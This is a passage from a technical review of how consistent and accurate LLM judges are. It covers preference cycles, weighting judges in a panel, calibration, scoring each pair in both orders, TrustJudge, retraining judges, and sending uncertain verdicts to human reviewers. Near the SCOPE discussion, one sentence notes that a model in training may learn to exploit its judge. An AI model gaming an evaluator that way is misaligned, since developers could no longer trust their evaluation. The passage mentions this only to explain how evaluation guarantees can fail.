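The answers have the same strengths for every judge, but a judge with a small σ responds more sharply to differences between them. If one answer is stronger by 1, a judge with a σ of 0.5 prefers it with probability 88%, while a judge with a σ of 2 prefers it with probability 62%. The method estimates the strengths and the values of σ together, choosing those that best fit all the judges' stated probabilities. Judges with erratic probabilities get a large σ and have less influence on the ranking.

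The fitted strengths never form a cycle, so the test is again whether the ranking improved. For summaries, the correlation with human rankings was 0.494 when eight small judges counted equally and 0.505 when BT-σ weighted them. One of the eight, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.504 alone, so weighting only brought the panel about level with its best member. On coherence, Gemma alone was clearly better than the weighted panel, at 0.612 against 0.574.

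The method is useful mainly because it reached this level without anyone having to know that Gemma was the best judge. It also did better than a version that used human labels to calibrate each judge. For replies in conversations, the correlation rose from 0.585 to 0.598, averaged over four qualities. However, BT-σ needs the probabilities a model assigns to its possible verdicts, which many commercial models don't provide.

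Weighting judges by accuracy does little to correct the errors they share. When Kohli weighted nine judges by their measured accuracy, the panel's score on RewardBench stayed at 92.7%. Across four datasets, neither this method nor a standard one that estimates each judge's error rates without labels closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's score and the score expected if the judges erred independently.

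Excluding some judges can help more, if a developer knows which ones to exclude. Hossain and colleagues found that removing one group of judges with similar errors corrected 104 of 319 wrong majority verdicts on RewardBench. But a method that used about 100 labeled examples to choose a voting rule picked the plain majority on all eight factuality datasets they tried.

Without labels, weighting can even strengthen a shared bias. Suppose five of eight judges consistently prefer longer summaries. Their verdicts fit a single ranking well, so BT-σ is likely to treat them as reliable and give less weight to the three that judge content. *Who can we trust?* acknowledges that, without ground truth, no such method can distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

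## Whether calibration, rubrics or retraining remove the cycles

As with panels, a remedy works only if it reduces cycles and also makes the judge's verdicts agree better with known answers or human ratings. A judge that ranked answers alphabetically would never produce a cycle, but its verdicts would be worthless. The more successful remedies cut contradictions by a sixth to three-quarters. Where researchers also measured accuracy, it rose by half a point to seven points, though part of the larger gains may come from how they scored ties.

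### Scoring each answer on its own

Pointwise scoring is the simplest way to remove cycles, but the resulting order often conflicts with the same judge's direct comparisons. Wang and colleagues had judges score answers from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. The two methods conflicted on 23.3% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B and 28.0% for GPT-4o, and a developer who collects only scores would miss these conflicts.

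Some of these conflicts are not reversals, because Wang and colleagues also count cases where the judge gives two answers the same score but prefers one of them, or gives them different scores but declares a tie. With only five possible scores, equal scores are common.

Ties probably explain an even lower rate of agreement in the Sage test. Feng and colleagues had each judge score every answer twice, averaged the two scores, and checked whether the higher-scoring answer also won the direct comparison. It did for 46–78% of pairs on the easy set, depending on the judge, and for 20% (DeepSeek-V3) to 42% (GPT-5-Chat) on the hard set. Without ties, random choices would agree half the time, so the low rates on the hard set probably reflect many pairs with equal scores or no clear winner, rather than judges reversing their own scores.

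*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) shows how closely scores can bunch together. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, gave 61% of 480 responses a score of exactly 0.85. When two responses had different scores, GPT-5, the reference judge, agreed with their order 73.6% of the time.

Sood also examined 49 pairs of responses to the same prompt. The small judge gave both responses equal scores in 23 pairs and chose correctly in 22 of the other 26. But 18 of those 26 pairs included a response from a system labeled "unhelpful", and the judge got all 18 right. It got only four of the remaining eight right. Pointwise scoring made cycles impossible here, but the judge still couldn't tell which response was better in the close pairs.

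Scores also guarantee a ranking only if each answer has one fixed score. Suppose a judge is unsure how to score three answers and would give them the following scores.

| Answer | Possible scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 every time | 3.0 |
| B | 2 (60% of the time) or 5 (40%) | 3.2 |
| C | 1 (40% of the time) or 4 (60%) | 2.8 |

The averages give the order B, A, C. But in a single trial, A outscores B 60% of the time, B outscores C 64% and C outscores A 60%. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that a judge's average or most likely scores can't represent such a cycle, while some methods that compare the whole distributions can. The paper describes transitivity as generally desirable in a judge, but the ability to represent cycles as essential for modeling preferences that really are circular.

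### Why a calibrated judge can still produce cycles

A judge is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the verdicts it gives with 70% confidence are right. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) reports that AI judges are usually overconfident.

How overconfident a judge appears depends on how the developer obtains its confidence. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared two methods on 490 pairs. The first reads the probabilities the judge assigns to the possible verdicts as it writes its answer. When these averaged 98% in favor of answer A, A was better only 61% of the time. The second asks the judge to state a probability. When the stated probabilities averaged 88%, A was better 76% of the time. The average error across five ranges of confidence was 27 percentage points for the first method and 12 for the second.

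Calibration and transitivity are separate properties, so a judge can be perfectly calibrated and never transitive. For example, a judge might produce only cyclic triples and assign 60% confidence to every verdict. If two of the three verdicts are right in 80% of the triples, and one is right in the rest, its accuracy is exactly 60%, which matches its confidence. Calibration does limit how confident such a judge can be. Its average confidence cannot exceed 67%, because at most two verdicts in a cyclic triple can be right.

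Correcting a judge's probabilities afterward usually leaves its cycles intact too. Sood fits a curve that turns the gap between two scores, d, into a probability of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4.26 × d))

The calibration curve converts a score gap of 0.10 into a 60% chance that the higher-scoring answer is better. The curve always stays above 50% for the higher-scoring answer, so it never changes which answer is ahead. A correction that lowers every 98% to 61% doesn't change this either, so any cycle in the original verdicts remains.

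Sood aims to estimate how often one system beats another across many prompts, and calibrated probabilities matter more for that than the direction of each verdict. Calibration also helps a developer decide which verdicts to doubt.

### Showing each pair in both orders

Judging each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results removes a source of error, because the order of the answers has nothing to do with their quality. In tests by Xu and colleagues, this reduced GPT-4-Turbo's intransitive cases by the 17–44% mentioned earlier, but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

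GPT-3.5-Turbo's strong position bias explains the difference. If it gives an answer a 97% chance of winning when the answer comes first and 4% when it comes second, the average is 50.5%, which Xu and colleagues count as a tie. Averaging therefore produced many ties, which led to more tie-based violations.

GPT-4-Turbo's averages retained more information about quality. Even among the three most similar models, 38% of its averaged preferences were spread across the full range from 0% to 100%.

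The method also made overall win rates more consistent with one another. Across 20 models, soft deviation, Xu and colleagues' measure of departure from the Bradley–Terry model, was 26% lower with four calls per pair, two in each order, than with one call in a random order. Some of that improvement would come from the additional calls alone.

Averaging cannot correct a bias that is the same in both orders, such as a preference for longer answers.

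### Combining probabilities to break ties

Wang and colleagues propose TrustJudge, a method meant to recover the information lost in ties and whole-number scores. It uses one procedure for scores and another for pairwise verdicts.

To score an answer, TrustJudge has the judge use a finer scale, such as 100 points instead of five. It then averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, and converts the result back to the original scale. In one of the paper's examples on a five-point scale, the judge gave a travel blog post a 62% chance of a 3 and a 38% chance of a 4. The ordinary score would be 3, while the average is 3.38. For Llama 3.1 70B, the full procedure reduced conflicts between scores and pairwise verdicts from 23.3% to 14.9%.

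For pairwise verdicts, the judge sees both orders and TrustJudge adds up the probabilities of each outcome:

m[k] = p₁[k] + p₂[−k]

Here k is 1 if the first answer wins, −1 if the second wins and 0 for a tie. The minus sign accounts for the swapped positions. TrustJudge chooses the outcome with the largest total. Suppose the judge gives these probabilities.

| | A wins | B wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
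| A shown first | 64% | 24% | 12% |
| B shown first | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Total | 106% | 70% | 24% |

The judge picks A in one order and B in the other, so the ordinary rule records a tie. TrustJudge picks A, because the judge favored A more strongly than it favored B.

The table shows the results for four judges. "Violations" is the share of five-answer sets with at least one transitivity violation, counting violations that involve ties. "Exact match" is the share of pairwise verdicts that agree with the human-checked reference.

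| Judge | Violations, ordinary rule | Violations, TrustJudge | Exact match, ordinary rule | Exact match, TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7% | 17.8% | 72.1% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0% | 8.5% | 75.7% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.2% | 4.4% | 80.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 6.0% | 78.7% | 81.5% |

Both measures improved for every judge, but breaking ties can improve them even if the judge learns nothing. If the coin-flipping judge described earlier must pick a winner for each pair, still at random, its violation rate falls from 59% of triples to 25%. Its exact match rises from 25% to 50%, because a tie is always wrong when the reference has a winner, while a guess is right half the time.

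Breaking ties at random could produce gains as large as the smaller ones in the table. Llama 3.1 70B's exact match rose by 1.2 points, which random tie-breaking would be expected to match if the ordinary rule had recorded ties on just 2.4% of pairs that had a clear winner. Llama 3.2 3B's gain of 6.9 points would require such ties on 13.7% of pairs. Wang and colleagues do not appear to have compared TrustJudge with random tie-breaking. That comparison would show how much of the improvement comes from the judge's probabilities.

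Another version keeps the verdict from whichever order has the lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. For Llama 3.1 70B, this worked almost as well as adding the probabilities, reducing violations in four-answer sets from 7.2% to 2.2%, compared with 1.9%. It did much worse with the Llama 8B model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning, where it reduced violations in five-answer sets from 64% to 42%, compared with 18.5% for adding the probabilities.

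The finer scores had some value as a training signal. Wang and colleagues used them to choose preference data for training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o rather than people judging the answers, the trained models' win rates were 3.2 and 3.7 points higher than with five-point scores. After a correction for answer length, the gains were 1.4 and 1.7 points, so longer answers may account for much of the improvement.

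### Checklists, ties and reasoning

Changing the prompt is easy, but the results vary. In the prompt tests by Xu and colleagues, described earlier, GPT-4-Turbo wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each instruction. Judging with the checklist barely reduced the model's intransitive cases. It made no difference without the tie band, so the small improvement involved only ties.

Asking the judge to reason first more than doubled the number of intransitive cases. In Sage, however, Feng and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that its verdicts became somewhat more consistent as effort increased.

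These findings are compatible because Sage mostly measures order flips, and reasoning also made GPT-4-Turbo less sensitive to order. It is unclear whether newer judges produce more cycles when they reason.

When GPT-4-Turbo could declare ties after reasoning, the count nearly doubled without the tie band but fell slightly with it. Yu and colleagues also found more contradictions when the prompt allowed ties. A developer could lower the count by forbidding ties, but a judge that can't tell two answers apart would then have to guess.

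Splitting a rubric into separate questions seems to reduce cycles more than giving the judge the whole rubric. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) tested both approaches on 100 prompts, with several responses to each from Qwen2.5 7B. One judge read the full rubric and gave an overall preference, while the other compared the responses on each item independently. With separate items, fewer prompts had a cycle and more had one response that beat all the others. Both judges still often produced cycles when there were many responses.

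Some of that increase is unavoidable with larger sets, so *Aligning with Logic* (2024) measures transitivity on sets of a fixed size. Some of the advantage of separate items may also come from having several judgments per pair, whose random errors can cancel.

Narrow criteria don't guarantee consistency either. Wang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B compare answers separately on factuality, coherence and helpfulness. With the ordinary rule for ties, an average of 44.7% of four-answer sets contained a violation. TrustJudge reduced this to 16.2%. To rule out cycles entirely, the judge would have to score each answer alone on every item and add up the points, which brings back the problems of pointwise scoring. (The fixed rubric in the Sage test, discussed earlier, mainly reduced order flips.)

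*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) varies the prompt to reduce cycles before a ranking method combines the verdicts.

### Judges trained for the job

Developers can also train a model specifically to judge. Feng and colleagues used Sage's hard set to compare six such judges with the models they were trained from. The last column shows how many changes per question remain after subtracting the minimum due to flips.

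| Trained judge | Base model | Flips, before and after | Changes, before and after | Remainder, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | 69% → 49% | 11.2 → 7.7 | 0.91 → 0.40 |
| JudgeLRM 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | 69% → 76% | 11.2 → 11.5 | 0.91 → 0.12 |
| M-Prometheus 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 82% → 53% | 12.4 → 8.2 | 0.21 → 0.26 |
| JudgeLRM 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 82% → 64% | 12.4 → 10.3 | 0.21 → 0.65 |
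| Prometheus 7B v2 | Mistral 7B | 77% → 59% | 11.6 → 9.5 | 0.09 → 0.63 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 57% → 44% | 8.9 → 6.6 | 0.27 → 0.04 |

Five of the six judges flipped less often after training. The remainder rose for three judges and fell for the other three. Because flipped pairs can hide cycles, the increases don't show that training created new ones, but the results provide no evidence that training removes cycles either.

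A better base model can matter more than specialized training. Skywork-Critic, the most consistent of the six, flipped on 44% of hard pairs, while Qwen3 4B, a newer general-purpose model half its size, flipped on 39%. Feng and colleagues suggest that JudgeLRM learned biases from its training data, and that the smaller version was less robust to the noise.

Yu and colleagues tried to remove contradictory verdicts from the training data. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to imitate the verdicts of a larger model, Qwen2.5-Max, after filtering those verdicts with a method called ELSPR:

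1. For each question, find the groups of answers connected by cycles or order flips, as in the researchers' measure of contradictions described earlier.
2. Rank the answers within each group by their total number of wins.
3. Delete the verdicts that contradict this ranking.

About 80% of the verdicts remained after filtering. The average share of answers in a contradictory group fell from 64.3% for judges trained on all the verdicts to 50.5% for those trained on the filtered ones. The drop was not due to having less training data, because when Yu and colleagues deleted 20% of the verdicts at random, the share did not fall. On the matching test sets, it was about 60% with either the full data or the random deletion, and 47% after filtering.

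It is less clear that the filtered judges produce fewer strict cycles, because the measure also counts order flips. The filter deletes at least one verdict from every flipped pair, so these judges were trained on fewer verdicts that depended on order. Much of the improvement may come from fewer flips.

Accuracy, measured as agreement with human annotators, rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, a difference of about four of the roughly 650 test questions. The teacher, Qwen2.5-Max, contradicted itself more than the filtered judges did but agreed with the annotators slightly more often, 68.9% of the time.

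The filter does find unreliable verdicts. In the published version, Yu and colleagues report that the deleted verdicts matched human judgments 51.2% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the rest. People also agreed with one another less on the deleted pairs. Deleting these verdicts may have done little for accuracy because they were nearly random, and random errors in training data partly cancel out. The filter would not catch a consistent mistake, such as a teacher's preference for long answers.

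### Sending doubtful verdicts to people

Instead of repairing a judge's verdicts, a developer can accept only the more reliable ones and have people decide the rest. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing which to accept. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) explains that it works with any judge, without retraining or assumptions about how the data are distributed. The method still needs a sample of cases with human ratings.

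*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* applies it to summaries that both people and AI judges rated from 1 to 5. For each summary in the calibration half of the data, the researchers measure the gap between the judge's score and the human score. They choose a threshold, q, large enough to cover the desired share of gaps. With 120 summaries and a target of 90%, q is the 109th smallest gap. For a new summary, the prediction set contains every rating within q points of the judge's score. If q is 1, a score of 3 gives the set {2, 3, 4}.

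The set is guaranteed to contain the human rating at least 90% of the time, on average over similar cases. All 16 combinations of judge and criterion met this target, but the sets were often too wide to be useful.

| Criterion | Average number of ratings in the set | Correlation between set width and the judge's error |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| Coherence | 3.9 | 0.16 |
| Consistency | 4.8 | 0.34 |
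| Fluency | 4.9 | 0.15 |

A set with all five ratings always contains the human rating, so it gives no information about the summary. A judge can produce wide sets and still rank summaries well. If a judge scored every summary exactly two points below its human rating, it would rank them perfectly, yet a score of 3 would produce a set of all five ratings.

The paper presents set width as a sign of whether to trust an individual score, because width and error have a correlation of 0.576 across all the data. That figure mostly reflects differences between criteria, since the correlation is much lower within each criterion. This is because, in the formula, width depends only on the judge's score once the threshold is fixed. With a q of 1, every score of 1 or 5 has a set of two ratings and every other score has a set of three, whatever the summary contains.

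This weakens the paper's rule for involving people, which is to accept a score if the set has at most two ratings and to consider human review if it has all five. With a q of 1, the rule would accept every extreme score. It would send nearly all fluency scores to people.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) accepts a judge's pairwise verdict only if its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is below a cutoff. The method shows the judge the two answers in both orders, averages its probabilities and calculates the entropy of the average, which reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50%. If the judge gives answer A 95% in one order and 85% in the other, the average is 90% and the entropy is 0.47 bits. If it gives A 95% and then 15%, the average is 55% and the entropy is 0.99 bits. The method uses labeled pairs to set the cutoff so that the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a chosen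 limit.

With a limit of 10%, SCOPE's actual error rate was 9.7–9.9%. Badshah and colleagues report that it accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler methods under the same limit. This gives the developer a direct bound on mistakes, which a cycle count does not. But the bound doesn't rule out cycles, since a judge with a 10% error rate can still make about 9% of triples cyclic. The guarantee may also fail if new cases differ from the labeled ones, for example because a model in training has learned to exploit the judge.

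When a judge must choose the best of several answers, a developer may not need a complete ranking. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) describes a method that first finds a shortlist that, with high probability, contains the answer people would prefer. The method then picks one automatically only if a statistical test supports the choice, and otherwise abstains or passes the decision on. Three good answers in a cycle could all stay on the shortlist, so the method would not have to break the cycle arbitrarily.

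*Calibrating LLM Judges* estimates confidence in the verdicts of judges that reason before they decide. It trains a small linear model to predict from the judge's internal activations whether a verdict is right. This takes less compute than other methods because it doesn't retrain the judge or call it repeatedly, but it requires access to the judge's internals, which commercial providers rarely give.

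A single human reviewer may not settle a doubtful case either, because people often disagreed about the hard pairs in the Sage test.

### Costs and remaining problems

Comparing ten answers in pairs takes 45 calls. The table shows how the main remedies change that cost.

| Remedy | Cost for ten answers | Evidence on accuracy | What it leaves unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scores | 10 calls | Often can't separate close pairs | Equal scores, conflicts with pairwise verdicts |
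| Averaging both orders | 90 calls | Removes position bias, but little evidence on accuracy itself | Biases that don't depend on order |
| TrustJudge | 90 calls and the model's probabilities | 1–7 points, partly from scoring ties as wrong | Confident mistakes |
| Eight checklist items, compared separately | 360 calls | No clear evidence | Cycles among many answers |
| Reasoning first | 45 longer calls | Fewer flips, but more cycles in one older judge | Cycles and consistent biases |
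| Training on filtered verdicts | Training data, then 90 calls to a small model | 0.6 points | The teacher's consistent mistakes |
| SCOPE | 90 calls, labeled pairs and human reviewers | Keeps errors among accepted verdicts below a set limit | Confident mistakes within that limit |

TrustJudge and SCOPE each use the same 90 calls as ordinary order swapping, so a developer who already shows the judge each pair in both orders and can see its probabilities can add either method without more calls. SCOPE also needs labeled pairs, which could be used to test whether TrustJudge is more accurate than chance on the pairs where the judge's verdict flips.
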